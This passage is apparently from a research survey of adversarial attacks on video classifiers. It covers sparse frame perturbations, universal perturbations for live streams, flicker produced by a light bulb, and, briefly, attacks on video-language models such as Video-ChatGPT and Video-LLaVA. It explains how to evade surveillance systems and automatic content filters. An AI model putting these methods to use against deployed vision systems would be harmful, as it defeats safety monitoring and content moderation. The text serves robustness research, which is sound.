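Small perturbations hardly transferred. At ε = 0.005, the one-shot attack lowered accuracy from 69.61% to 65.34% on the TV-L1 system and from 68.94% to 68.26% on the Farneback system. At ε = 0.035, accuracy fell to 29.76% and 28.01%. This resembles the 2013 experiments on digits, in which perturbations transferred well only after being enlarged.

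At ε = 0.035, recomputing the gradient lowered accuracy by a further 13 points on the FlowNet2 system, but only by about 6 on the TV-L1 system and 3 on the Farneback system. The recomputed gradients probably fit details of the FlowNet2 system that the other two do not share. Even these figures favour the attack that recomputes the gradient, because it kept changing frames until the target system made a mistake, which requires access to that system's predictions.

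One-shot perturbations transferred better to TV-L1 at budgets up to 0.015 and better to Farneback at larger budgets. Inkawhich and colleagues could not explain the switch. They had tuned FlowNet2 to imitate TV-L1, which may account for part of TV-L1's advantage at small budgets. The classifiers also differed between systems, so the flow algorithm may not be the only cause of the loss in transfer.

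### Three-dimensional networks and transformers

The iterative gradient-sign attack needs no special route for the gradient when a network takes pixels directly, and it works on such networks with small budgets. In *Overcomplete Representations Against Adversarial Videos*, Lo, Valanarasu and Patel (2020) used five steps of one brightness level each, within a budget of four levels, to attack a 3D ResNet-18, a residual image network rebuilt with three-dimensional filters. Lo's tutorial reports a similar result for the much deeper 3D ResNeXt-101. In *Analysis and Extensions of Adversarial Training for Video Classification*, Kinfu and Vidal (2022) attacked the same kind of network after tuning the step size to the budget.

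Jiang and colleagues used clips of 32 frames at 224 by 224 pixels, the same size as in the linear example. They attacked SlowFast, which processes the video at two frame rates, and a non-local network, which compares distant points in space and time. *Fast Adversarial Training with Weak-to-Strong Spatial-Temporal Consistency in the Frequency Domain* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) included Video Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small blocks of space and time. The table gives the results for undefended networks.

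| Network | Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D ResNet-18 | UCF101 | 4/255 | 76.9% | 2.6% | Lo, Valanarasu and Patel |
| 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 3.3% | Lo |
| 3D ResNeXt-101 | UCF101 | 4/255 | 92.3% | 2.7% | Kinfu and Vidal |
| Non-local network | Kinetics-400 | 4/255 | 100% | 5.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
| SlowFast | Kinetics-400 | 4/255 | 100% | 4.0% | Jiang and colleagues |
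| 3D ResNet-18 | UCF101 | 10/255 | 51.1% | 1.2% | Wang, Liu and colleagues |
| Video Swin | UCF101 | 10/255 | 59.9% | 12.8% | Wang, Liu and colleagues |

The clean accuracy is 100% because Jiang and colleagues kept only videos that all their networks labelled correctly. They chose one video from each of 100 classes, so the difference between 4% and 5% is a single video.

In Kinfu and Vidal's tests, a budget of 4 brightness levels cut accuracy to 2.65%, and raising the budget to 15 levels lowered it only to 1.89%.

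Much of Video Swin's apparent advantage over the convolutional networks disappears under a better attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a standard set of several attacks, which lowered the transformer's accuracy from 12.8% to 3.3% with the same budget. On HMDB51, its accuracy was 7.5% under the iterative attack and 1.6% under AutoAttack.

Two of the groups in the table also ran the one-shot and frame-by-frame attacks on networks without optical flow. On 100 UCF101 videos, the accuracy of Kinfu and Vidal's 3D ResNeXt-101 fell from 93% to zero under either attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured accuracies of 12.2% and 12.5% on their 3D ResNet-18, and 19.3% and 20.7% on Video Swin. One gradient was therefore enough to fool these networks on most videos, and going frame by frame again had little advantage. The budgets may not match those in the table, so these figures do not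 show precisely how much repeated steps add.

The broadest comparison is *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, October 2026), which reports results for nineteen video classifiers, from older convolutional networks to recent transformers, on 100 videos from Kinetics-400. Their average clean accuracy was about 71%. With a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps, the iterative gradient-sign attack lowered average accuracy to 5.2% and succeeded on 93% of the videos that the models had labelled correctly.

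Transformers were not clearly harder to fool than convolutional networks. Averaged over all the attacks in the benchmark, the success rate was 66% on TimeSformer, 62% on Video Swin and 69% on VideoMAE, a transformer that learned by filling in hidden parts of videos. It was 77% on R(2+1)D and 55% on TSM, both convolutional networks. Accuracy on clean videos was also a poor predictor of robustness. UniFormerV2 had the highest clean accuracy, at 86.7%, but attacks on it succeeded 69% of the time. The lowest success rate was 49.5%, on TAdaFormer, whose processing over time adapts to the video.

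Plinskiy and colleagues conclude that robustness depends less on the broad type of network than on how it combines evidence across frames. This is plausible, but their averages support it only weakly. Without a defence, five of the seven attacks they compare reduce accuracy to below 10%, while the other two leave it at 65% and 67%. These two weak attacks therefore contribute most of the average accuracy, and a model can rank well by resisting them. The attacks on TAdaFormer also used an average of 18.9 of their 20 steps, compared with about 13 on TimeSformer, so a longer attack might have fooled TAdaFormer more often.

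## Changing only a few frames

An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly may have to alter nearly every frame to fool a model that averages its scores over the frames. Many video models weigh frames less evenly. A recurrent network carries the effect of one frame forward in its internal state, and a convolutional network can give some frames several times the weight of others. Against such models, changing a few frames, or even one, is often enough to change the label of the whole clip. Changing fewer frames also takes less computation, and many attackers expect viewers to miss the change.

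### A norm that favours few frames

Wei and colleagues built their 2018 attack on the L2,1 norm. Let E_t be the part of the perturbation that falls in frame t. The L2,1 norm adds up the L2 norms of the separate frames:

‖E‖₂,₁ = Σ_t ‖E_t‖₂

A perturbation that changes four frames, each by an L2 norm of 1, has the same L2 norm over the whole clip as one that changes a single frame by an L2 norm of 2, because √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. The first has an L2,1 norm of 4, and the second has an L2,1 norm of 2. In general, at the same L2 norm, a perturbation spread evenly over k frames has an L2,1 norm √k times as large as one confined to a single frame.

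The two norms differ most in how much they increase when the attacker changes a clean frame. If one frame already has a change of norm 2 and the attacker adds a change of norm 0.1 to a clean one, the L2 norm rises only from 2 to about 2.0025, but the L2,1 norm rises from 2 to 2.1. An optimiser with a penalty on the L2,1 norm therefore leaves a frame clean unless changing it raises the loss enough to outweigh the added penalty.

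The attack solves this problem for a clip X with the true label y:

minimise λ‖M·E‖₂,₁ − ℓ(y, J(X + M·E))

Here J is the network, ℓ is the loss, and the constant λ sets how heavily larger perturbations are penalised. M is a mask with ones in the frames that the attacker may change and zeros in the rest. The loss is log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the right label. Lowering p from 0.9 to 0.5 raises this loss by 1.61, but lowering it from 0.1 to zero adds only 0.11, so once the network is clearly wrong the optimiser mostly shrinks the perturbation. The search starts from values of 0.0001 because the L2,1 norm has no gradient at zero.

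### How the effect spreads through a recurrent network

The main target was a network that extracts features from each of 40 frames and passes them to an LSTM, which predicts a label at every frame. Changing an early frame alters the LSTM's state and can affect every later prediction, while changing the last frame can affect only that frame's prediction. The optimiser concentrated on early frames even without a mask limiting which frames it could change. In one UCF101 video of a crawling baby, it left the last 20 frames almost unchanged, but the network still mislabelled them.

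Wei and colleagues then used the mask to allow changes only in the first eight frames. The network still mislabelled many of the clean frames that followed. The effect fades with time, and in one of the four printed examples the network labelled the last four frames correctly.

| Frames changed, out of 40 | Fooling rate | Mean perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
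| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

The mean perturbation in the one-frame attack is about 28 times that in the attack on all 40 frames, so the fooling rates in this table do not show how well changing one frame would work with the same limit on each pixel. It is unclear whether the mean covers the whole clip or only the changed frames. The second is more likely, because a mean of 1.93 over 40 frames would require an average change of about 77 brightness levels in the one altered frame, and that frame looks normal in print.

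Since the effect spreads forward, the attacker can compute a perturbation for only the first part of a clip. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds for 40 frames, 1.37 seconds for 20 and 0.09 seconds for one. The plain L2 norm worked better here than the L2,1 norm, which would have left some of these few frames unperturbed.

The next table gives fooling rates for perturbations of the first 20 frames. The vanilla RNN is a recurrent network without gates, and the GRU is a gated network similar to the LSTM. The last model has no recurrent layer and averages over the frames.

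| Network attacked | Made on vanilla RNN | Made on LSTM | Made on GRU | Made on average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla RNN | 95.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| LSTM | 95.2% | 100% | 92.4% | 96.8% |
| GRU | 95.2% | 97.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| Average pooling | 71.0% | 76.8% | 66.7% | 87.3% |

The averaging model was the hardest to fool with perturbations made on other models. Even the perturbations made on it fooled the LSTM more often than they fooled the averaging model. This supports the idea that memory helps the attacker, since in the averaging model the 20 clean frames still count towards the right label. The averaging model is the recurrent model without its recurrent layer, so the networks probably share the part that processes single frames, which makes the table weaker evidence about transfer in general.

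The same group also computed one perturbation for many videos at once. It fooled the network on all the training videos and on 95.2% of the test videos.

Wei and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to explore adversarial examples in video. Hosseini and colleagues had fooled Google's video service the year before, and Huang and colleagues had attacked stacks of game screens. Wei and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if it covers only small perturbations of action-recognition videos.

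### Why the position of the frame matters

Mu, Soriano Marcolino and colleagues (2021) repeated the one-frame attack with their own models in *Sparse Adversarial Video Attacks with Spatial Transformations*. Changing the first of 40 frames fooled a CNN with an LSTM on 52.8% of UCF101 videos, close to the original 59.7%. The same attack on I3D, the three-dimensional network, succeeded only 10.1% of the time.

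Three-dimensional filters do not protect a model from changes to a single frame. The first frame was a poor choice. Mu and colleagues also tried their own attack, which shifts pixels slightly as well as adding noise. On I3D, it succeeded 47.6% of the time on the first frame and 99.9% of the time when they could choose the frame. On the LSTM model, choosing the frame raised the success rate only from 56.2% to 57.2%, because the best frame was usually near the start anyway.

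The attack used Bayesian optimisation to choose which frames to change, trying a few frames and using the resulting losses to decide which to try next. Trying every frame in turn gave the same fooling rates but took 70 seconds per video instead of 16.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2020) worked out in *Just One Moment* why some frames are much more vulnerable to attack than others. They attacked one frame at a time in 4,000 Kinetics-400 videos, using the iterative gradient-sign attack with 30 steps. Each of their three target networks took 32 frames as input.

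In I3D, the weak frames were numbers 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31. The first layer covers five neighbouring frames at a time and moves forward two frames between positions. The pooling layer after it keeps only every second result, so the remaining positions are four frames apart. With the usual padding at the start of the clip, they are centred on frames 1, 5, 9 and so on. The average sizes of the filter weights for the five frames are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so the last frame has more weight than the other four together. That last frame is frame 3 in the group centred on frame 1, and frame 7 in the next group.

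SlowFast was most vulnerable at frames 1, 5, 9 and so on to 29. One of its two pathways takes all 32 frames and the other takes every fourth, and the vulnerable frames are exactly the eight that enter both. The third network, ir-CSN, skips no frames in its first layers and was vulnerable at every frame. With a budget of 16 brightness levels, perturbing even its most resistant frame gave a fooling rate of 75.4%. Its first and last frames were somewhat more vulnerable than the rest, probably because the zeros that pad the ends of the clip make a perturbation there stand out.

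An attacker can find the weak positions without any gradients. Hwang and colleagues added random noise of up to 64 levels to one frame at a time, and 100 clips were enough to identify the weakest frame in each network. They then attacked only that frame:

| Network | Frame | 2 levels | 4 levels | 8 levels | 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
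| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

Unlike the 2018 figures, these rates share a pixel budget, so they are better evidence that changing one frame can be enough to fool a model. Uneven weights explain why some frames are more vulnerable, but ir-CSN spreads its attention evenly across frames at the start and still fails, so uneven weights cannot be the only reason one frame is enough.

Hwang and colleagues also ran the 2018 attack for comparison and measured fooling rates of 81% on I3D, 72% on SlowFast and 68% on ir-CSN. Mu and colleagues reported only 10.1% on I3D, but the two groups used different versions of the model and different datasets, and Mu and colleagues allowed only 100 optimisation steps on the first frame. A single fooling rate for the sparse attack on I3D therefore means little without details of the experiment.

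The weak positions also depend on where the clip starts. If the model begins one frame later, an altered frame 31 becomes frame 30, which I3D hardly uses. An attacker who edits a video file has to know how the model samples it, or change several frames to cover the possibilities. Hosseini and colleagues used knowledge of the sampling to attack Google's service in 2017. *CAVALRY-V* (2025), an attack on video-language models, perturbs every frame because changes to specific frames may fail against models that sample differently.

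### Choosing frames and regions together

An attacker can also restrict the change within each frame. In *Efficient Robustness Assessment via Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Focus on Videos*, Wei, Wang and Yan (2023) trained two small networks to make both choices at once. One selects frames and the other selects a 65-by-65-pixel patch in each frame. Both learn by reinforcement, with a reward after each step of the attack if the wrong label has gained on the right one. The first is also rewarded for selecting about ten frames that represent the video well, and the second for selecting patches that contain whole objects.

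Each part was tested on 20 HMDB51 videos with the C3D network. The attacker had no access to gradients and had to estimate them from the model's outputs.

| Where the attack may change the video | Fooling rate | Mean perturbation | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 73.3% | 6.37 | 3,662 |
| Chosen regions in all frames | 88.3% | 4.21 | 2,670 |
| Chosen frames, whole | 93.3% | 4.53 | 2,757 |
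| Chosen regions in chosen frames | 100% | 3.35 | 2,227 |
| Random regions in random frames | 86.7% | 3.62 | 2,632 |

An attacker does better with fewer pixels because it has to estimate gradients from a limited number of queries, and the estimate gets noisier as the number of pixels grows. The last row fits this explanation, as even a random restriction raised the fooling rate from 73.3% to 86.7%. Learned choices added another 13 points. An attacker with exact gradients might gain nothing from the restriction except a smaller perturbation, since an attack on the whole video could always leave the unhelpful pixels alone.

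The final perturbation is also less sparse than the method suggests. The two networks select again at every step, so the finished video contains overlapping patches from all the steps.

Attacks on video-language models have since used similar selection methods, with mixed evidence that the selection matters. In *FMM-Attack*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) kept the L2,1 norm and the frame mask, but chose the frames with the most optical flow. They attacked Video-ChatGPT and had GPT-3.5 grade its answers from 1 to 5. The average grade fell from 3.20 on clean videos to 2.00 when they changed 80% of the frames, but only to 2.75 when they changed 20%. Changing random frames instead gave almost the same grades, 2.01 and 2.78, so the number of frames mattered far more than which ones they changed.

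In *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026) select the frames of a driving video that best match its captions and alter only the objects that a detector finds in those frames. This succeeded against Video-LLaVA-7B on 32.6% of videos. Adding a stage that targets moving regions and makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike raised the rate to 71%. They judge success by how few words the new answer shares with the old one. That may overstate the damage, because a model can describe the same scene correctly in other words.

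### Extra frames and borders

An attack can also leave the original video intact by perturbing only frames added to it. In *Appending Adversarial Frames for Universal Video Attack*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2019) added black frames with the words "thanks for watching" to the end of a video. In their printed example, these frames changed the label only when they were perturbed.

With two such frames, the attack fooled six networks on 95% to 100% of UCF101 videos, about as often as perturbing the original frames did. The mean perturbation was between 0.02 and 0.14, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 when the original frames were perturbed. This comparison overstates the method's advantage, because it measures only the change from a plain closing frame and doesn't count adding that frame as a change to the video.

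Appended frames were less effective at forcing a particular wrong label. On one version of I3D, they succeeded 27.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for changes to the original frames. They transferred better to other networks, though unevenly. Chen and colleagues computed perturbations on five networks and tested them on the sixth. Depending on which network they left out, appended frames fooled it 2.0% to 77.6% of the time, and ordinary perturbations 0% to 35.7%.

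Unlike an attack that is sparse in time, an adversarial border changes every frame, but only at the edge. In *Adversarial Framing for Image and Video Classification*, Żołna, Zając and colleagues (2018) considered an attacker who wants to get a forbidden video past an automatic filter without spoiling it for viewers. They trained a single border by gradient steps on many videos and put it around every frame of every video, so it does not flicker.

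The attack targeted a 3D ResNeXt-101 that takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels and labels 85.95% of UCF101 clips correctly. An adversarial border one pixel wide lowered its accuracy to 65.77%, two pixels to 22.12% and four pixels to 2.05%. Four-pixel borders of random noise and plain black left accuracy at 79.74% and 84.59%, respectively, so the presence of an unfamiliar border does not explain the result. The four-pixel border makes up about 13% of the enlarged frame and is easily visible.

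### What each attack holds fixed

The fooling rates in this literature are hard to compare because each method limits something different.

| Attack | What the attacker may not exceed | What remains free |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Number of frames | Size of the change, at a price |
| Hwang and colleagues | One frame, and a maximum change per pixel value | Pattern within that frame |
| Wei, Wang and Yan | Change per pixel value, and number of queries | Frames and regions |
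| Chen and colleagues | Number of added frames | Size of the change to them, at a price |
| Żołna and colleagues | Width of the border | Every colour in the border |

Mu and colleagues show how much the choice of limit can matter. They tested the 2018 attack on the I3D network, changing one frame per video. With an L2,1 limit of 0.09, it fooled the network on 41.8% of videos, compared with 93.7% for their own attack. They then limited the change by structural similarity, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. With a required similarity of 0.96, the 2018 attack's success rate fell to 10.1%, while theirs rose to 96.2%. Their attack optimises this index directly, so the second test favours it. They also found that compressing the video could remove noise added to a single frame, whereas shifted pixels tended to survive.

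None of these numbers measures whether people notice the changes. Hwang and colleagues tested this with 15 viewers, who watched an original and an altered video for three seconds each and reported whether they saw a difference. When only one frame was altered, even by 16 brightness levels, viewers reported a difference less often than they did for pairs of identical videos. They often spotted the change when the altered frame was shown as a still picture for two seconds. They easily noticed the colour flicker used by Pony and colleagues, which changes every frame.

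This is some evidence that a brief change is harder to see than a spread-out one, which is disputed. But the test used only four source videos, and it compared fine noise in one frame with a tint over the whole picture. It did not show viewers the same pattern in both brief and spread-out form.

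## One perturbation for many videos, live streams and filmed scenes

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy claimed in 2014 that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact input it is added to. If so, a single perturbation should fool a model on many inputs. Such universal perturbations are especially useful against live video, because an attacker has little time to compute a new perturbation for each clip and does not know what the next clip will show. In 2018 experiments by Wei and colleagues, one perturbation already fooled their network on 95.2% of new videos.

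In a linear model, a perturbation shifts the scores by the same amounts for every input. A perturbation that raises the score for "ironing" far enough therefore makes the model label every video "ironing", which is wrong for all videos except those that show ironing.

### Averaging the loss over many videos

In a deep network the input gradient differs from one video to the next, so the attacker looks for a compromise. Given N training videos x_n with labels y_n, the problem is

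maximise (1/N) Σ_n L(x_n + δ, y_n) subject to max |δ_i| ≤ ε

Each step of the search follows the average of the videos' gradients. If g_(n,i) is the gradient of video n at pixel value i, the linear approximation allows the average loss to rise by at most

ε Σ_i |(1/N) Σ_n g_(n,i)|

Because the average is inside the absolute value, gradients with opposite signs cancel. Suppose three videos have gradients of 3, 2 and −1 at one pixel value. Separate perturbations would raise their losses by 3ε, 2ε and ε, or 2ε on average. A shared perturbation would raise the average loss by only 1.33ε. A shared perturbation can never do better than separate ones, and it matches them only if the signs agree.

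An attack can succeed far less often when one perturbation has to work on several images. Li (2021), in *Spatial and Motion Context for Adversarial Attacks on Vision Systems*, altered photographs of faces so that a recognition network misidentified the person as someone chosen in advance. With a fixed limit on the size of the change, this worked 39.9% of the time for a single photograph. When the same perturbation had to work on two photographs of the same person, the rate fell to 2.28%, and with three it fell to 0.6%. If success on each photograph were independent, the rate for two would be about 16%, so the two photographs evidently needed perturbations in different directions. This attack was targeted, however, whereas most universal attacks on video accept any wrong label.

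### A stream with no known starting point

Li's team described a universal attack on live video in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018), and Li's dissertation also covers it. The target was C3D, which takes 16 frames at a time. A program that monitors a camera slides a 16-frame window along the stream. The attacker cannot tell where each window begins, so they can only repeat a 16-frame perturbation end to end. If a window starts at the perturbation's ninth frame, C3D receives perturbation frames 9 to 16 followed by frames 1 to 8.

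This misalignment weakens the attack because the best perturbation for a frame depends on its position in the clip. Li ran the iterative gradient-sign attack on UCF101 and compared the perturbations it produced for the same frame in different positions. The average correlation between those for the fifth and ninth positions was only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical perturbations.

The team trained on all 16 circular shifts of the perturbation so that it works wherever the window starts. They trained a generator, a network that turns 100 random numbers into 16 frames of perturbation, instead of optimising the pixels directly. No value in the perturbation is larger than ten brightness levels. A generator usually learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its output from real data. Here C3D, with its weights fixed, replaced that second network, and the team used backpropagation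 through C3D to adjust the generator. The attacker does all this work beforehand and only has to add the finished pattern to the stream.

Under the linear approximation, the ideal perturbation for circular shifts is one picture repeated 16 times. Over the 16 shifts, each frame of the perturbation occupies every position in the clip once, so all 16 frames have the same average gradient and the same best pattern. On UCF101, the frames of the circular perturbation did look alike, and the attack worked about as well when the team restricted it to one repeated picture.

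On Jester, a dataset of 27 hand gestures, the frames of the perturbation differed more from one another. Li suggests that C3D can recognise many UCF101 actions from appearance alone but needs motion to tell gestures apart. A perturbation that must change over time to work at every starting point relies on something the linear approximation leaves out.

### Fooling one action and sparing the rest

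A perturbation that fools a surveillance system on everything may give itself away, because the system starts to report many people doing rare things. Li's team therefore made "dual-purpose" perturbations, which fool the classifier on one chosen action and leave its other answers alone. If p(y) is the probability of the right label, the generator learns to minimise

λ Σ_target −log(1 − p(y)) + Σ_others −log p(y)

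The first sum covers clips of the chosen action and is small when C3D gets them wrong. The second covers all other clips and is small when C3D gets them right. The constant λ sets the balance between the two sums.

In a linear model, such a perturbation exists unless the chosen action's weights are a linear combination of the other classes' weights. If they are not, some direction lowers that action's score without changing any other. Such a direction is likely to exist with 602,112 inputs and only 101 classes, although the perturbation may need a larger budget.

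The table shows the results for the UCF101 action "apply lipstick".

| Perturbation | Start of the clip | Lipstick clips misclassified | Other clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Universal | Known | 84.0% | 45.2% |
| Dual-purpose | Known | 84.5% | 88.0% |
| Dual-purpose | Average over 16 starts | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| Circular dual-purpose | Average over 16 starts | 84.0% | 87.5% |

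Sparing the other actions cost the attack nothing here, and training on circular shifts recovered what it had lost through misalignment.

The results for gestures were less uniform. For "sliding hand right", the circular version raised the error rate from 52.4% to 85.1%, averaged over all starts, while C3D still recognised 81.0% of the other gestures. For "shaking hand", a repeated picture fooled C3D 70.9% of the time, but the attack was hardly stealthy because it also cut accuracy on the other gestures from 89.9% to 54.8%. Li attributes the difference to "sliding hand right" having a close neighbour, "sliding two fingers right", which "shaking hand" lacks. All of these tests were white-box attacks on a single type of network.

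### Smooth noise that transfers

An attacker who does not have the target's weights needs a perturbation that also transfers between networks. In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) built one, called U3D, from formulas that computer-graphics programs use to draw natural-looking textures. They extended two of these, Perlin noise and Gabor noise, so that the texture also varies smoothly over time. The Perlin version has only five settings, such as the wavelength in each direction, and the Gabor version has three.

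The search for good settings uses changes in a surrogate model's features rather than the loss. It looks for the noise that most changes the features in the model's layers, averaged over a set of public videos and all time shifts. The reasoning is that intermediate features are more alike across networks than final outputs are, so noise that disturbs them should transfer better.

Xie and colleagues tuned the noise on the C3D model with 500 videos from HMDB51, changing each pixel value by at most eight brightness levels. They then measured fooling rates on UCF101.

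| Perturbation | C3D | I3D |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform noise in each pixel | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| U3D with random settings | 43.2% | 40.3% |
| Tuned U3D, Perlin noise | 82.6% | 80.4% |
| Tuned U3D, Gabor noise | 85.4% | 82.9% |

Roughly half of the effect needs no tuning. In a linear approximation, the effects of independent noise mostly cancel. Smooth noise shifts the values of neighbouring pixels in the same direction, so its effects add up wherever the gradients at those pixels have the same sign.

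The I3D column is good evidence of transfer because the search used neither I3D nor any UCF101 video. In the same comparison, the circular perturbation from Li's team fooled C3D 80.2% of the time and I3D only 54.4%, although that attack was designed to leave most actions correctly classified. Xie and colleagues also tested every pairing of five networks and found transfer rates between 81% and 97%. Those rates count only videos that had already fooled the surrogate, which may be easier to attack.

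The attack's success depended little on when the noise started. Across ten starting points in each video, the Perlin version still fooled C3D 81.2% of the time. In a live test, the team sent recorded videos across a local network and added the noise on the way, which took 14 to 17 milliseconds per frame for the UCF101 videos. The action classifier failed in 44 of 50 runs and a detector of crimes and accidents in 49 of 50. Because the videos came from stored files instead of a camera, the test checked the attack's speed but not the effects of lenses or lighting.

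U3D is also hard to see. The team showed 74 students pairs of videos and asked whether they differed. The students reported a difference in 14 of 386 pairs with U3D noise and in 7 of 354 pairs of identical videos. They reported a difference in 304 of 356 pairs with the circular perturbation from Li's team, which Li had described as nearly imperceptible. The two budgets are close, at ten levels and eight, so the pattern probably affects visibility more than the budget does here.

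Later work relies even less on video models. For example, *Breaking Temporal Consistency* (2023) uses image models to make universal perturbations for video.

### One colour per frame

The flickering attack of Pony and colleagues is far more restricted, because it can only shift the colour of each whole frame. Two penalties keep the flicker faint:

thickness: D₁ = (1/3T) Σ_t ‖δ_t‖²

roughness: D₂ = (1/3T) Σ_t ( ‖δ_(t+1) − δ_t‖² + ‖δ_(t+1) − 2δ_t + δ_(t−1)‖² )

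Here T is the number of frames, and δ_t holds the red, green and blue offsets of frame t. The first part of D₂ penalises any change between frames. The second penalises sudden changes in trend, so it is zero for a steady rise of 0, 1, 2 but large for a spike of 0, 1, 0.

A third term pushes the network towards a wrong label. It drops to zero once the right label's probability is a set margin below that of the top wrong label, and after that the optimiser only makes the flicker fainter and smoother. In one run with a margin of 0.05, the label changed at step 40, and the optimiser used most of the remaining steps, up to about 600, to reduce the flicker.

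The table gives the results on I3D with Kinetics-400. Thickness and roughness here are the percentages used earlier, not the squared penalties.

| One pattern for | Fooling rate | Thickness | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One video | 100% | 1.0% | 0.83% |
| All videos of one action | 90.2% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| All videos | 93.0% | 15.5% | 15.7% |
| All videos, with unknown timing | 83.1% | 18.0% | 14.0% |

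A pattern made for one video changes each pixel by about 2.5 brightness levels on average. The universal pattern needs about 40 levels, which is no longer a small change.

At that strength, even random flicker causes errors. Pony and colleagues compared the universal pattern with a random one, in which each offset was either the lowest or the highest value in the universal pattern.

| Largest offset allowed | Random flicker | Universal flicker |
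|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 93.0% |

About half of the 93% therefore reflects the network's ordinary fragility to strongly flickering video. Transfer rates also need to be compared with random flicker. Among three 18-layer convolutional networks, patterns made on one fooled another 56% to 75% of the time at the 20% limit, which is 12 to 17 percentage points more than the best random flicker.

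### What the restriction costs the attacker

The linear picture shows how much an attacker gives up by using a uniform offset. Take one colour channel of one frame, and let g_p be the gradient at pixel p. An attacker who can change each pixel separately raises the loss by ε Σ_p |g_p|. With a uniform offset, every pixel has to move in the same direction, so the gain is

ε |Σ_p g_p| ≤ ε Σ_p |g_p|

The flicker can never gain more than the free attack, and it gains as much only if no two gradients in that channel have opposite signs. If four pixels have gradients 3, −2, 1 and −1, the free attack gains 7ε and the flicker's uniform offset gains ε.

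A frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 gradients per channel. If they all had the same size and random signs, their sum would typically be only 224 times the size of one gradient, so the offset would have to be 224 times as large as a free perturbation to have the same effect. The 2.5-level offset that fools I3D on a single video would then match a free perturbation of about 0.01 of a level, far less than any attack described so far has used. The gradients within a frame therefore probably have the same sign more often than they would by chance, unless the linear approximation fails for offsets of this size.

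The restriction still makes the attack much less effective. Universal flicker with offsets of up to 13 levels fooled I3D on only 26.2% of Kinetics videos, while U3D fooled it on more than 80% of UCF101 videos with eight levels. The comparison is rough because the datasets and the trained models differ.

The unsynchronised pattern is harder to reconcile with linearity. If I3D were linear, the best uniform perturbation for unknown timing would be a constant tint, which has zero roughness, by the same argument as for circular shifts. The optimised pattern had a roughness of 14%, even though the loss penalised roughness. I3D apparently responds to changes in brightness themselves, whenever they occur.

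A uniform offset leaves the shapes and movements in the scene unchanged, except where pixels reach the limits of their range, so a person would still recognise the action. Yet an attacker can change the label by choosing only 270 numbers, three per frame, rather than millions. Overall lighting therefore influences how these networks classify actions. An obvious check would be to train the same networks on clips with random flicker and repeat the attack, but Pony and colleagues left defences to future work.

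### A light bulb in the room

Because the offset is the same across the frame, an attacker can try to produce it with a lamp instead of editing the video. Pony and colleagues put a colour-changing bulb in a room where a camera filmed a person performing actions. I3D labelled the latest 90 frames twice a second. The pattern has to darken the scene as well as brighten it, so they ran the bulb at about half its maximum brightness and raised and lowered it from there. They also matched the bulb's colours to the camera's response and smoothed the pattern, since a bulb takes time to change.

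In one version of the test, they recorded the scene without any attack, computed an unsynchronised pattern for that recording, and played it in a similar scene with the person in a different position and different clothes. I3D's output changed from "ironing" to "drawing". The change was delayed because replacing 90 frames at 25 frames per second takes 3.6 seconds. In the other version, they used a universal pattern, which requires no recording of the scene. They acknowledge that people can see this pattern.

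These tests show that the attack can work outside a computer, but not how often. The evidence is example videos filmed with one bulb and one camera. Pony and colleagues give no fooling rate for the filmed scenes, and do not report how many scenes they tried or how far the bulb was from the person. The 83.1% for unknown timing comes from digital tests.

Real light also differs from the uniform offset in the digital attack, because a lamp brightens pale and nearby surfaces more than dark or distant ones. In a large or sunlit room, the same bulb would contribute a smaller share of the light and presumably have less effect. Pony and colleagues suggest that visible flicker may not matter if nobody is watching the video, or if viewers mistake it for a faulty light.

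Li proposed another physical attack, which would put a transparent film carrying the repeated picture over the camera lens, but did not test it.

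## Attacking video classifiers without their gradients

An attacker who cannot compute a target's input gradient must either transfer adversarial examples from a surrogate model, as in the 2013 experiments with digits, or query the target. Transfer needs no access to the target but often fails. Querying usually succeeds eventually, but a single video can take thousands of queries.

### Networks that rely on different moments

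On video, transfer can also fail because two networks may base the same answer on different parts of the clip. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, tested this on six networks. (Zhipeng Wei led this work, and Xingxing Wei led the 2018 sparse attack.) The six were 50-layer and 101-layer versions of a non-local network, SlowFast and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), which combines features from several depths to handle actions at different speeds.

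They ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics-400 clips by their importance to each network. Two of their measures were how much the loss rose when they blanked out a frame and when they replaced it with the average of its neighbours. A third used the gradients in the network's last convolutional layers. The rankings of different networks correlated only weakly. This agrees with the one-frame attacks of Hwang and colleagues, who found I3D and SlowFast most vulnerable at different frames.

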